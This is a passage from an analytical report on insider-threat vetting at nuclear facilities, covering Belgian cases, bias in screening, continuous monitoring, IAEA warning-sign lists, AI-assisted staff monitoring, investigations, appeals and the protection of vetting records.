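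Belgium tightened its checks after these cases and the sabotage of Doel-4 in 2014. In the year to March 2016, the regulator kept 40 people out of nuclear facilities. After the Brussels bombings that month, authorities temporarily revoked the clearances of 11 workers at Tihange, Belgium's other nuclear power plant, according to The Conversation's *Is Belgium's nuclear security up to scratch*. Scheerlinck cited the 40 refusals as proof that the system was working, but they prove only that officials were willing to refuse people, not that those people were dangerous.

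The regulator later published De Laet's *Aftercare Guidelines*, which gives advice on monitoring staff after screening. The guidelines suggest that personnel departments automatically tell the site's security officer about changes such as a marriage or a new address, so that the officer can inform the national security authority. They also recommend reporting foreign travel. A travel report on Boughalab would have come too late, unless he had made suspicious trips before the one in November 2012.

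### How often extremists have sought radioactive material

The Belgian cases are alarming but unusual. Baweja, Dunning and Rogers (2025), in *Enhancing Nuclear and Radiological Security in Polarized Times*, looked for a trend in a University of Maryland database of 565 plots and attacks by non-state groups and individuals worldwide. Insiders took part in five of the 69 events involving radioactive or nuclear material and in 19 of the 496 chemical and biological events.

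The table groups the 69 events by the main perpetrator's ideology.

| Years | Traditional religious | Ethno-nationalist | Right-wing | Other or unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1995–1999 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 2000–2004 | 18 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 31 |
| 2005–2009 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| 2010–2014 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2015–2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Baweja and colleagues found no clear increase, and the last ten years of the table have the fewest events. But the table stops in 2019, before the pandemic and the attack on the US Capitol, which they cite in describing a rise in extremism. The database also relies partly on media reports, which miss plots that authorities keep secret, and it leaves out purely financial crimes such as Smirnov's theft.

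Five insiders in 30 years are too few to support a profile of extremist nuclear workers. Ethno-nationalists were behind most of the events in the late 1990s, but religious extremists were behind most of them in the early 2000s, so an assessor trained on one period's cases could easily have overlooked the next period's extremists. The researchers' main recent example is Brandon Russell, an American neo-Nazi. In 2017, police investigating a killing at his shared home in Florida found explosives and the radioactive elements thorium and americium there.

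The researchers also examined how employers make such threats more likely. They point to abusive managers, unfair treatment and obstacles that prevent people from doing their jobs. An operator can correct these without asking anyone about their beliefs. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers found little work on how organizations contribute to deliberate insider attacks and drew instead on studies of ordinary workplace misconduct.

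### Social media

A public social media post, such as a photograph with an armed group, can reveal an association that a referee would not mention. The IAEA draft suggests that an inappropriate post by someone who already has access could lead to a new assessment. Since 2016, American clearance investigators have been allowed to search public posts, but not to ask for passwords.

Social media searches favour people who are careful about what they post. Someone planning sabotage can post nothing or use a false name, while an honest applicant may have posted jokes over ten years that now look bad to an assessor. Assessors can also misread irony, especially in translation. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's trials of social media screening, mainly of immigration applicants, had no adequate way of measuring whether the screening worked.

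A search may also reveal an applicant's religion, sexuality or health, which the assessor then cannot forget. De Laet describes one arrangement in which a separate department or a private detective consults the sources and sends the recruiters only advice. In another, the employer keeps a checklist of the sources it consulted and destroys the documents containing personal data. This protects privacy, but it could leave a refused applicant unable to show that an offensive post was someone else's. Keeping the disputed item until the appeal deadline has passed would solve this.

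The Belgian guidelines allow automated profiling only in exceptional cases set out in law, and require a human to take part in the analysis. This is a sensible minimum, though a hurried reviewer may accept whatever the software flags.

### Nationality and religion as evidence

The most serious criticism of these checks is that they can treat a person's nationality or religion as evidence of disloyalty, though both are very weak evidence. About 500 Belgians went to fight for Islamic State in Syria or Iraq, according to an estimate in DW's *A nuclear terrorism threat made in Belgium*. Even if Belgium had only 500,000 Muslim residents, a low estimate, 99.9 per cent of them would not have gone. A plant that refused every Muslim applicant would turn away about a thousand people for each one who might have left to fight, and very few of those fighters would have attacked a reactor.

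Official guidance can encourage this mistake. An appendix to the Belgian guidelines lists possessing and using a foreign passport as a sign of links to suspicious third parties, alongside glorifying violence. The guidelines warn that a single sign proves nothing, but the list still counts a dual national's foreign passport against them.

In France, a person's family and associates can count against them in decisions about access to nuclear plants. In 2016 the operator EDF refused to renew a contractor's access to the Saint-Alban nuclear power plant, where he had worked for several months. Conseil d'État's *N° 444826* (2022), a decision by France's highest administrative court, upheld the refusal. The court relied on intelligence notes stating that the man professed to belong to the Salafist movement, that someone had reported his wife for radicalization, and that he was in contact with several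 other people reported for the same reason.

The judgment does not describe any threat, crime or breach of plant rules by the man. Two of the three notes the court cited date from 2019, more than two years after the refusal. His contacts may well have justified concern about recruitment, but a report about his wife is weak evidence about him, and a religious affiliation is weaker still. He did win one point. The appeal court had asked only whether the refusal was obviously wrong, but the Conseil d'État ruled that judges must examine whether the person's characteristics really are incompatible with access, which may help others.

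Suspicion based on ethnicity can also harm security by distracting investigators. In 1999 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist, during an investigation into whether China had obtained warhead secrets. Prosecutors brought 59 charges but never accused Lee of passing secrets to another country. After nine months in solitary confinement, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised for the detention. A former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos said Lee's ethnicity was a major reason he was suspected, but other officials denied this. Lee had broken serious rules by copying weapons data onto tapes. But a Justice Department review criticised investigators for focusing on him too early and leaving other possible sources of a leak unexamined.

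Appeals provide some evidence of how often officials make mistakes. Belgium's appeal body for security clearances, certificates and advice decided 357 cases in 2025 and changed the original decision in about 30 per cent of them, according to Comité R/I (2026), the committee that oversees the country's intelligence services. The figures cover all sectors and do not separate out cases about religion or foreign ties. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals is probably lower. Even so, officials should not treat a refusal as proof that someone is dangerous when so many contested decisions are changed on appeal.

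### Judging conduct instead

Defenders of vetting can reply that it need not exclude whole groups. The IAEA draft calls for determinations free of discrimination and personal prejudice. Assessors can ask everyone the same questions, require everyone to report the same contacts, and refuse access only for something the person has done or a specific source of pressure. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives has also considered a bill to remove one kind of exclusion by letting people who live abroad, or have only recently moved to Belgium, apply for a nuclear security certificate.

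This reply works well for recruitment, conflicts of interest and collusion, which usually leave some trace in conduct, but it is less convincing for coercion. The physicist with parents abroad has done nothing wrong, but the risk to her is real, and an assessor cannot judge it without considering the country. The assessor should then look at where her relatives live and how that government treats such families, not at where she was born. This protects someone whose whole family has emigrated, but most of the people it counts against will still be immigrants and their children.

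Judging conduct can also become a way of judging religion. An employer may reasonably object to a future supervisor who refuses to shake women's hands, but devout people of several faiths do this, and it is weak evidence that someone would commit sabotage. An assessor can test for this bias by asking whether the same behaviour would raise concern in a member of the majority religion.

Reporting duties depend on honesty, so they are least useful against someone who intends to deceive. They also burden honest staff unequally. An employee with 30 relatives abroad has far more visits and calls to report than one with none, and more chances to forget one and later appear to have concealed it. Operators can reduce the unfairness by asking only about close or unusual contacts, giving examples of what counts, and letting staff correct an innocent omission without penalty.

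## Watching for changes after access is granted

A trustworthiness determination becomes less reliable with time because it describes a person's situation on the day it is made, which is why De Laet compares screening to a photograph. People tend to behave consistently, according to the IAEA draft on trustworthiness programmes, but a traumatic event can change them. Smirnov began stealing long after Luch hired him, and Boughalab passed his background check before Sharia4Belgium existed. These cases may be typical, since Schouten reports the view that insiders more often develop a motive after joining than arrive with one. If that is right, even a perfect initial check would let most future insider adversaries through.

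Operators and authorities have four main ways to keep a determination current.

| Method | What triggers it | Who receives the information first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reassessment | A date, such as every five years | The authority or official who decides on trustworthiness | A crisis can develop between checks |
| Self-reporting | An event in the person's life, such as an arrest | A manager, the personnel department or the security office | It relies on honesty and memory |
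| Observation | A worrying act or change at work | The same people, or a hotline | Colleagues may stay silent |
| Automatic alerts | A new entry in a database, or unusual activity on a door or computer system | Security staff or a vetting agency | Systems notice only what they record |

The IAEA also expects monitoring to deter people, because people who know they are being watched adjust their conduct. It concludes that aberrant behaviour by someone who has been cleared could point to a planned malicious act. This inference is weak, because someone planning a theft has a strong reason to behave well at work, while someone who is ill or grieving may be unable to.

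### Periodic reassessment

The IAEA draft gives five years as an example interval between assessments. The competent authority sets the interval, taking into account the person's role and previous determinations. People with temporary or limited access normally have only one assessment. The IAEA's 2020 guide on insiders recommends more frequent and more thorough checks for network administrators and people who work with nuclear material than for personnel staff.

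Checks made years apart can easily miss a crisis. Suppose someone acts eight months after a personal crisis begins, about the longest delay in PERSEREC's finding on spies and life events. A check every 60 months has a 13 per cent chance of falling within those eight months. A yearly check has a 67 per cent chance, but it costs five times as much, and the assessor still has to notice the crisis.

The draft therefore adds unscheduled assessments. A new partner, a conviction, a long absence, disciplinary proceedings or a move to a job that requires stricter checks can each lead to one. The authority should write down these criteria in advance, so that a manager cannot order a reassessment merely to put pressure on someone.

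Scheduled checks can also fall behind. In 2018 the American government had a backlog of about 725,000 background investigations, including both new cases and reinvestigations. When a reassessment is late, the operator has to either suspend someone who may have done nothing wrong or rely on an out-of-date determination. The IAEA recommends warning people well before their access expires, but this doesn't help when the authority is causing the delay.

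### Self-reporting

Self-reporting can alert the operator within days to an event that a scheduled check would find years later. The draft's examples of such events include arrests, marriage or divorce, the birth or adoption of a child, bankruptcy, foreign travel and treatment for mental illness. The State or competent authority decides which events staff must report, how quickly (an arrest may need faster reporting than a marriage), and what happens if they do not.

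The American access rule for commercial reactors, 10 CFR 73.56, imposes a narrower reporting duty. Staff must promptly report any legal action that could lead to imprisonment, a court order or a court appearance, except minor matters such as parking and speeding tickets. This duty is specific enough to be easy to follow and enforce, but it would not have required Smirnov to mention his money worries.

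Self-reporting works best for specific, documented events. Staff are unlikely to report a growing resentment of their manager, and many do not recognise their own decline. Dishonest staff will also leave out whatever matters most. The operator can reduce innocent omissions by asking everyone the same few questions once a year, perhaps at the annual security briefing that De Laet recommends.

### Observation by supervisors and colleagues

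Supervisors and colleagues can notice things that people do not report about themselves. In a behaviour observation programme, the operator trains them to recognise and report worrying conduct. The American rule requires such a programme and a yearly review by each person's supervisor. A supervisor who has had little contact with the person must also interview them. This matters for staff who work nights or at another site, whose supervisor may know them mainly by email.

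Under the IAEA draft, people can report concerns to a manager, the personnel department, the security department or an anonymous hotline. Each passes the report to an independent department, which decides whether to hold an inquiry and sends the result to the competent authority. The department's independence matters because the manager who receives a report may be its subject, or may want to keep a valuable employee at work. The draft also recommends telling the person who made the report that someone is looking into it, while keeping the outcome confidential.

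Colleagues often say nothing, however, and Schouten calls their unwillingness to report a major challenge. They may like the person, doubt what they saw or fear that a report will end a career. One example is the case of Jack Teixeira, an American airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit and leaked classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of his superiors knew of as many as four incidents, including his taking notes on classified material and reading intelligence unrelated to his job. Some members of the unit deliberately withheld the full details because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report could have shortened the leak by several months.

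Teixeira's colleagues had already noticed the warning signs, so more training in spotting them would not have solved this problem. They needed to believe that the response to a report would be proportionate. An operator can encourage that belief by publishing anonymized examples of reports that led to a conversation, a week's leave or no action at all.

Some reports will be malicious, so the IAEA wants a policy on deliberately false accusations as well as protection for people who report in good faith. The operator has to apply the policy on false accusations only to provable lies, because staff who fear punishment for being wrong will not report their concerns.

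### Automatic alerts and continuous vetting

Automatic alerts come from a plant's own systems or from outside records. The plant's door and computer logs can show an unscheduled visit to a storage vault, repeated wrong entry codes or a fingerprint that does not match the badge. The 2020 guide recommends reviewing refused requests for access as well as approved ones. An employee may also set off an alarm on purpose to see how quickly the guards arrive, so the security office should look into an unexplained false alarm even when nothing is missing.

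The largest programme based on outside records is the continuous vetting of people with American security clearances. Automated searches of criminal, terrorism, financial and public records run for as long as someone holds a clearance. When a search finds something, staff at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency check whether it concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. If so, investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides whether the clearance should continue. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by late 2021, and the system is replacing reinvestigations that took place every five or ten years.

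Continuous vetting covers clearance holders at nuclear weapons sites, but it does not replace the fixed-interval checks at commercial reactors.

The great advantage of automated searches is speed. If police arrest a technician in the second year of a five-year cycle, the agency can learn of it in days instead of three years. But a search cannot find a private loan, a grievance or a crime that police never recorded, and foreign records are often out of reach. None of what Teixeira's superiors saw would have appeared in a criminal or credit database. A State that dropped its interviews and supervisors' reviews to pay for automated searches would lose the kind of information his superiors had.

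### How Belgium combines the methods

The Belgian regulator completed De Laet's guidelines in 2024, at the end of a three-year project with the industry. Belgian law makes each organization's security officer responsible for following up on people who have been vetted. One officer cannot watch everyone, so most of the advice is about getting information to that officer. Operators choose which measures to adopt, and the regulator advises them to consult staff representatives first.

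The guidelines recommend regular interviews between employees and their line managers, with a standard questionnaire and a written record. A manager who sees someone every day may miss a gradual change that is obvious from comparing this year's notes with last year's. The record also makes it harder for a manager to invent a history of bad behaviour after an argument.

Staff can raise concerns through an online form, an email address, drop boxes around the site or a trusted colleague. A report should state who did what, when and where, and why it seemed worrying. De Laet warns against filling gaps with assumptions. A small group from the security, personnel and well-being departments then compares the report with access logs and other relevant information. Anyone too close to the reporter or the subject may have to step aside.

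De Laet is inconsistent about how often this group should meet, allowing periodic meetings in one passage but preferring in another that the group stay "dormant" until a member raises a case. Meeting only on request protects privacy, because officials do not review people nobody has complained about. But if three departments each receive a minor report about the same person, nobody might ever connect them. A short quarterly meeting covering only people with more than one report would be a reasonable compromise.

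Contractors are another weakness. Their security officers have the same duty to monitor staff, but De Laet notes that exchanging information with them does not always go smoothly. This gap matters because Boughalab, whose case had alarmed Belgium, worked for a contractor. An operator can require reporting in the contract and name the person who must receive the information.

### The IAEA's two lists

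The IAEA draft divides warning signs into 13 kinds of aberrant behaviour and 15 potential insider adversary indicators. Aberrant behaviour may mean only that someone needs help, but even one insider adversary indicator could justify further investigation. The table groups both lists by subject.

| Subject | Aberrant behaviour | Potential insider adversary indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Work and rules | Unwillingness to follow rules; repeated irresponsibility; disregard for authority or difficulty accepting criticism; dissatisfaction with the employer or competent authority | Unusual working hours; unexplained absences; unusual interest in information outside the job |
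| Access and material | None | Attempts to obtain sensitive information or enter areas without authorization; unauthorized removal or sabotage of material, information or digital assets |
| Health and mood | Illegal drug use, or abuse of legal drugs or alcohol; a condition that impairs performance or judgement; inability to cope with stress, or signs of unusual stress; significant changes in behaviour | Failure to disclose relevant medical conditions; uncharacteristic changes in appearance or behaviour |
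| Honesty, hostility and crime | Deceit or unreliability; verbal hostility or uncontrolled anger; physical aggression or threats; conduct that warrants a criminal investigation or leads to arrest or conviction | Questionable judgement, integrity or loyalty; association or sympathy with criminals or terrorists |
| Money and outside ties | Financial problems linked to gambling or irresponsibility | Unexplained affluence; unreported conflicts of interest; unreported foreign travel; unreported or concealed contacts with foreign nationals; unreported contacts with foreign governments, armed forces or intelligence officials |

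The indicators differ greatly in strength. Removing nuclear material without authorization is the malicious act itself, yet it is on the same list as unusual working hours. Changes in behaviour are on both lists, so the same bad mood could lead to an offer of help or to an investigation. The draft assigns no weights, so operators have to decide how much each indicator matters.

Unusual working hours alone are weak evidence of an insider threat because honest staff often work them too. An engineer may stay late to finish repairs during a shutdown, avoid traffic or work around a child's school day. A sign is useful only if insider adversaries show it much more often than other staff. Since insider adversaries are also very rare, almost every alarm based on unusual hours would be false.

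The same late evening becomes more serious if the engineer also opened design files for another part of the plant and tried a locked vault. In its 2020 guide, the IAEA asks operators to examine such signals together for this reason. But several signs can share one innocent cause. A new baby can make someone tired, irritable, short of money and often absent, which an assessor could mistake for four separate warnings. Before adding signs together, the assessor should ask whether one event would explain them all.

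De Laet's guidelines make double counting more likely. They list more than 120 signs in 18 groups, ranging from theft to daydreaming and hearing problems. Increased irritation with colleagues and a change in personal hygiene each appear in two groups. De Laet cautions that a single sign does not necessarily justify an in-depth investigation but that several may, so an employee whose only sign is irritability could seem to show several. The guidelines' advice to look for behaviour that is unusual for that individual is more useful than the length of the list.

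Asking staff to report colleagues' dissatisfaction with the employer is particularly risky. Nuclear plants depend on people who complain about worn valves and missed inspections. If managers treat complaints as a security concern, staff will make fewer of them, and the plant will become less safe. An operator should exclude safety complaints and union activity from the signs it asks people to report.

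### The critical path

A list of signs does not explain how a trusted employee becomes a danger. Shaw and Sellers (2015) offer an explanation in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Their model has four parts, which together make a hostile act more likely:

1. **Predisposition:** the person already has a vulnerability, such as a history of breaking rules, a psychiatric condition, poor social skills or risky associates.
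2. **Stress:** something goes wrong at work, at home or with money.
3. **Concerning behaviour:** the person starts to break rules, quarrel with colleagues or misuse systems.
4. **Poor organizational response:** managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or react in a way that makes the person angrier.

Ivins fits the model well, given his history of stalking and burglary, his alarming email to a former colleague and the Army's failure to follow up his psychiatric records. Smirnov fits it poorly because, although he was under financial stress, he had no known history of misconduct and his colleagues apparently noticed nothing that a manager could have mishandled.

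The supporting evidence comes mainly from studies of people who had already done harm. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders in American critical infrastructure. About 80 per cent of the insiders had behaved in a concerning way at work beforehand, and other people had almost always noticed. Most had a grievance, and the attack usually followed a specific event, such as a dismissal or a dispute with the employer. PERSEREC's research on spies gives weaker support for the role of stress, since a recent life event was a trigger in only a third of its sample.

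These studies show that warning signs are common among known insider adversaries, but they do not measure how many honest employees show the same signs. Divorce, debt and arguments at work are ordinary, and nearly everyone who goes through them remains trustworthy. Hindsight also biases the evidence, because colleagues who know that someone committed sabotage will remember old quarrels as warnings. A fair test would follow a large group of employees for years and compare those who caused harm with those who did not, but insider attacks are too rare for most organizations to attempt it.

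The model is therefore poor at predicting who will attack, but useful for deciding what managers should do. Managers cannot change someone's past and can prevent only some kinds of stress, but they control how they respond. An employee who starts breaking minor rules after a divorce may need a conversation, some leave and temporary relief from sensitive work. These steps are worth taking even if the person would never have harmed anyone.

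### How unfair management creates disaffection

Managers can also cause the stress they are supposed to notice. The IAEA draft lists five organizational factors that can weaken people's honesty and reliability over time:

- poor communication that makes people feel unjustly treated
- favouritism, such as promoting less qualified staff
- failure to recognise exceptional work
- harassment, disrespect or a hostile workplace
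- neglect of security culture

The IAEA attributes these factors to mismanagement, not to employees' personal circumstances. A technician who loses a promotion to the manager's friend may begin to complain, avoid colleagues and do only the minimum, all of which are warning signs. If the manager then reports the technician as disaffected, the technician has a second grievance, and the security office receives a file that does not mention the promotion.

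Resentment of this kind has led to sabotage. Schouten writes that Bunn and Sagan attribute many known cases of nuclear sabotage to disgruntled workers, who presumably wanted to send management a message, not to spread radioactivity. A disgruntled worker may be easier to stop than a terrorist, because a fair hearing could remove the motive.

The 2020 guide recommends good working conditions, rewards and recognition as security measures. De Laet considers good personnel management the basis of a reliability programme and advises operators to match people to jobs by temperament as well as skill. These measures are cheap compared with guards and sensors, and they benefit staff who would never be a threat.

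Monitoring can make people feel mistreated. De Laet warns that acting against someone can create a threat that did not exist before. Operators can reduce this risk by applying the same checks to everyone with the same access, including managers, and by explaining what the checks are for. They should also look at where reports come from. If one team of 12 produces as many reports as the other 200 employees, the security office should examine the team's manager before examining the team.

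Fair treatment is a limited defence against insider threats. It will not protect a coerced employee or dissuade a committed extremist, and even a fair manager has to disappoint people. Explaining a decision and letting employees challenge it can make a missed promotion easier to accept, but some people will stay angry.

### AI tools for monitoring nuclear staff

Artificial intelligence (AI) could help operators search more logs, records and video than people have time to examine. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a review for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, identifies six types of system, each with its own risks. The review covers existing research and commercial products, but the researchers did not test the products themselves.

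| Type of system | What it does | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and document verification | Compares faces and documents with trusted records and flags possible forgeries | Accuracy may differ between demographic groups |
| Trustworthiness | Scores people's records or picks out items for review | Old biases in the records may affect the score |
| Behaviour observation | Learns normal patterns of movement and computer use and flags departures from them | It may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour |
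| Impairment detection | Looks for fatigue or intoxication in signs such as eye movements, speech and heart rate | It may mistake a disability or illness for intoxication |
| Access control and patrolling | Identifies people at doors, scans bags and patrols with robots or drones | It may act before a person can intervene |
| Nuclear material accounting | Looks for unusual transactions in records of nuclear material | It may flag ordinary variations in the work |

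The main technical obstacle is that nuclear facilities have supplied very few known insider cases, and developers need some to train a system and others to test it. They therefore rely on substitute measures, which may not reflect how a system would perform at a real plant. For instance, Baweja and colleagues cite a system that detected signs of weapons-related activity with 99 per cent accuracy, but only in a computer model of a research reactor. Even a system that accurate can be useless as an alarm if the event is rare enough.

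Developers can create artificial data, as the IAEA has done for nuclear material accounting. This helps them train a system to detect the kinds of theft they have thought of, but not others. A system trained on real records can also learn the wrong standard for which losses to expect. Software trained on the losses that Luch accepted as normal might have ignored Smirnov's thefts.

Baweja and colleagues conclude that operators should not use AI to predict who will become an insider threat. Such predictions are unlikely to be accurate, and a false one could lead to an innocent person losing their job. AI should instead give information to trained evaluators, who make the decision and can explain it. Evaluators may also know things that sensors don't record, such as a recent bereavement.

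The study applies this principle unevenly. It includes systems that combine criminal, financial and employment records into a score of how likely someone is to be a concern, which is hard to distinguish from a prediction. The study acknowledges that poor performance may be an insurmountable obstacle for trustworthiness systems. Automated doors are also an exception to human decision-making, but they are easier to defend because a guard can quickly correct a wrongly locked door, while a wrong risk score could affect someone for years.

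Human review is also less reliable than it sounds. Baweja and colleagues point to extensive evidence that people rely too much on automated advice, so an evaluator with 50 alerts to clear in a morning may approve the software's conclusions without checking them. An operator can test for this by inserting alerts it knows to be wrong and counting how many the evaluators reject. It can also have evaluators record their own opinion of a case before they see the score.

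Newer AI systems can read long personnel files far better than those available when the study appeared in September 2025, but they still have few confirmed insider cases to learn from. Operators can therefore use AI most confidently for tasks where a person can check the answer, such as finding a mismatch between two material records or a conviction missing from a questionnaire.

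## Investigating a concern, suspending access and hearing appeals

A report about a colleague is only an allegation. Ignoring it may leave a dangerous person with access, but if the operator overreacts, staff will stop reporting. The IAEA draft on trustworthiness programmes divides the response into five steps: deciding whether an inquiry is necessary, planning it, carrying it out, reporting the results and acting on them.

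Suppose someone rings a power station's hotline about an engineer who services cooling pumps in a vital area. Since a divorce two months ago, the engineer has stopped eating with the team, barely speaks and has missed four shifts.

### Deciding whether to inquire

The operator first compares a report with its written criteria for behaviour of concern. It also notifies the competent authority, which may take over if the report involves sabotage, misuse of sensitive information or the unauthorized removal of nuclear material. A report that an engineer seems withdrawn would normally stay with the operator.

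De Laet also suggests testing the report itself by asking whether anyone can verify it if it is anonymous, whether the caller knows the engineer well enough to judge, and whether the caller would gain from the engineer's removal. A rival for promotion may still be telling the truth, so such a motive is a reason to look for confirmation before going further. Here the shift roster can confirm the absences in minutes.

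The divorce could explain both the isolation and the absences, and in many jobs a supervisor could simply ask how the person is coping. But this engineer works on safety equipment, so a short inquiry is reasonable.

### Planning the inquiry and hearing the engineer

The operator decides what the inquiry should find out, who will conduct it, how, and by when. The investigator should be impartial and trained for the work. A narrow question, such as whether the absences have an explanation and whether the engineer is fit to work in the vital area, limits the search. The investigator can probably answer it from the roster and door logs. The IAEA draft also allows investigators to read emails and text messages where national law permits, but the messages of someone going through a divorce would reveal a great deal unrelated to their work.

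If another issue comes up, the investigator can widen the inquiry, open a separate one or leave the matter alone. An investigator who finds nothing wrong with the absences might go on to search expense claims and then old emails until something looks bad. The operator can prevent this by requiring a second official to approve any change of scope.

The engineer should have a chance to respond, and should have access to an assistance programme from the moment they learn of the inquiry. Investigators should tell witnesses about the policy against retaliation and whether the engineer will be able to see what they said. If the engineer works for a contractor, De Laet wants the contractor's security officer to take part.

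In this example, the engineer explains that two of the missed shifts clashed with custody hearings and the other two followed sleepless nights. Court letters confirm the hearings, and the investigator finds nothing unusual in the door logs. In the report, the investigator should give these facts, answer the original question and justify the conclusion.

### Restricting access in the meantime

The operator may have to decide about someone's access before it knows the facts. The IAEA recommends using criteria written in advance to decide whether to suspend a person during an inquiry. But American operators must immediately remove anyone who appears impaired from duties covered by the fitness-for-duty rules, as the NRC notes in its 2026 proposal.

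A suspension protects the plant if the suspicion is right. If the suspicion is wrong, the suspension takes work and company away from someone who may have little else, and De Laet warns that it can make people lose trust in their employer. In the engineer's case, a temporary ban on working alone would remove most of the risk and do much less harm. If a supervisor had found the engineer asleep beside a pump, a full suspension would be justified.

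When an operator suspends an engineer's access, it must update the door and computer systems at once, because the engineer's badge will otherwise keep working. It should tell the engineer about the suspension and any right of appeal. The supervisor, the personnel department and, where appropriate, the medical department also need to know, so that they can support the engineer until any appeal is over.

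The IAEA asks for timely inquiries but sets no deadline, so a suspension meant to be temporary could last for months. Having someone other than the investigator review the suspension each week would help, and so would continuing to pay the suspended employee.

### The four outcomes

The draft lists four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What speaks for it | Finding that could justify it for the engineer |
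|---|---|---|
| No action | The report is mistaken or unproven, or the behaviour has a good explanation | The engineer had approved leave, and the roster was wrong |
| Continued access, with monitoring | The concern is real but mild, and normal work may help the person recover | Hearings and poor sleep explain the absences, and the engineer's work is sound |
| Reduced or withdrawn access while managers address the causes | The person could cause harm, but the problem is probably temporary | Exhaustion has led to mistakes on the pumps |
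| Revocation | There is serious doubt about the person's trustworthiness | The engineer lied about the absences and tried to enter a storage vault |

Based on the facts found, the engineer should keep access but be monitored. The supervisor could arrange shifts around the hearings and meet the engineer every week for three months. A fixed end date matters because, without one, the engineer could be monitored for years over one difficult spring.

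An operator can withdraw a person's access while it deals with the causes of a concern, then restore access once those causes have gone. To revoke a positive determination, the operator withdraws access and also asks the competent authority to cancel the determination. The person can then return only after a favourable reassessment or a successful appeal. The IAEA's threshold for revocation is "sufficient doubt" that the original determination still holds, a term each State has to define for itself.

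De Laet suggests giving the person a summary of the findings and, if the inquiry has damaged their trust in the organization, having their manager monitor them more closely. Closer monitoring could feel like punishment to someone the inquiry has cleared. A meeting about their return to normal work and a written statement that the concern was unfounded would be more likely to restore trust.

### Who hears the appeal

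The IAEA suggests only that States "might wish" to allow appeals where their laws permit. In its model, the competent authority sets up a panel whose members had no part in the original decision. The person appealing can attend a hearing and should know in advance whether a lawyer or union representative may come too. Afterwards they receive a written decision with reasons, unless national security prevents it.

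Appeals protect the plant as well as the employee. An official who has to defend a decision before a panel is more likely to check the evidence first, and staff who expect a fair hearing have less reason to hide their own problems. Written reasons are essential, because an employee cannot correct an error, such as a wrong roster, without knowing that the decision relied on it. If some of the evidence is secret, the authority can often provide a summary that doesn't reveal where it came from.

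If the competent authority appoints the appeal panel, the panel may be reluctant to overrule it. A separate body is more credible, like the one in Belgium, which changed about 30 per cent of the decisions it reviewed in 2025.

In the United States, operators and unions have fought over whether anyone outside the company can overrule its decision to refuse or revoke a worker's access. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016), a federal appeals court held in 2012 that NRC rules permitted outside arbitrators to review these decisions. The case was between the operator Exelon and an electrical workers' union. The NRC's staff disagreed with the court. They considered a new rule, a policy statement or no change, and recommended a rule that would leave the final decision to operators alone (NRC, 2019).

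Rayment (2016) opposed the change on behalf of a union branch with 230 members at the Oyster Creek plant, calling Exelon's procedures for refusing and revoking access unfair. The commissioners dropped the rulemaking in August 2019 by three votes to one. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third-Party Reviews of Access Authorization, Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019) warned that this left operators at risk of enforcement action if they reinstated someone whose access they had revoked.

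The operator, not the arbitrator, is accountable for what a reinstated person does. But a company that reviews its own decisions has an interest in finding them correct. One compromise would let an arbitrator overturn findings of fact and order a different official to make a new decision, but not order the plant to restore access.

### Why vetting files are a target

A vetting file contains secrets that a blackmailer could use and shows who has access to what. An inquiry adds colleagues' suspicions and, in the engineer's case, the details of a divorce.

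A theft of background investigation records can affect millions of people. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background investigations, announced that intruders had stolen such records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses and partners. The intruders also took the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people, which can't be changed like a password.

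American officials suspected China. OPM said at the time that it had no information suggesting the data had been misused, but this is limited reassurance because people who give in to blackmail rarely report it.

Under the IAEA's rules for these files, people should see only the information they need for their work. The engineer's shift planner, for example, has to know that the engineer may not work alone, but not why. Anyone who can see or change the files should have passed a trustworthiness assessment at the appropriate level, and a second qualified person should verify each new or altered record. The IAEA also recommends logging every use of the files and penalizing unauthorized use.

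These measures work best against a curious or corrupt clerk. They are weaker against an outsider with a stolen login. The OPM intruders used one taken from a contractor that carried out background checks. A log would record the intruder as the contractor, so someone has to notice that the contractor's account is suddenly copying thousands of files. The IAEA also allows a State to keep its records centrally, which makes them easier to guard but means that a single successful theft can expose everyone.

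Destroying old files limits the damage from a theft. OPM said that anyone it had investigated since 2000 was very likely affected, so the intruders obtained about 15 years of records. The IAEA recommends keeping the determination and the reasons for granting or revoking access for as long as the determination lasts. States can keep them for a set period after the person leaves, or longer if there are national security concerns. Operators should then destroy them securely and document the destruction.

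Auditors and appeal panels need some of this material, so an operator cannot destroy everything at once. It could keep the decision and the reasons for it, but destroy bank statements and interview notes once the deadlines for appeals and audits have passed. The IAEA wants operators to keep records of suspensions for use in future assessments. It makes no exception for suspensions that ended with the person being cleared, so the file should state that outcome prominently.

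Leaks also make vetting less effective. The IAEA warns that mishandling personal information could make people less willing to disclose what assessors need to know. If the engineer's colleagues found out about his or her custody dispute through a leak, the next employee with a family crisis would probably not report it.

### False reports and retaliation

A malicious colleague can use the hotline to get a rival removed, and an insider adversary could use it to direct suspicion at someone else. The IAEA's policy is against deliberate lies. De Laet goes further and suggests that operators may treat "unjustified" reports as serious misconduct. That wording is too broad, because it could cover an honest mistake by the colleague who called about the engineer.

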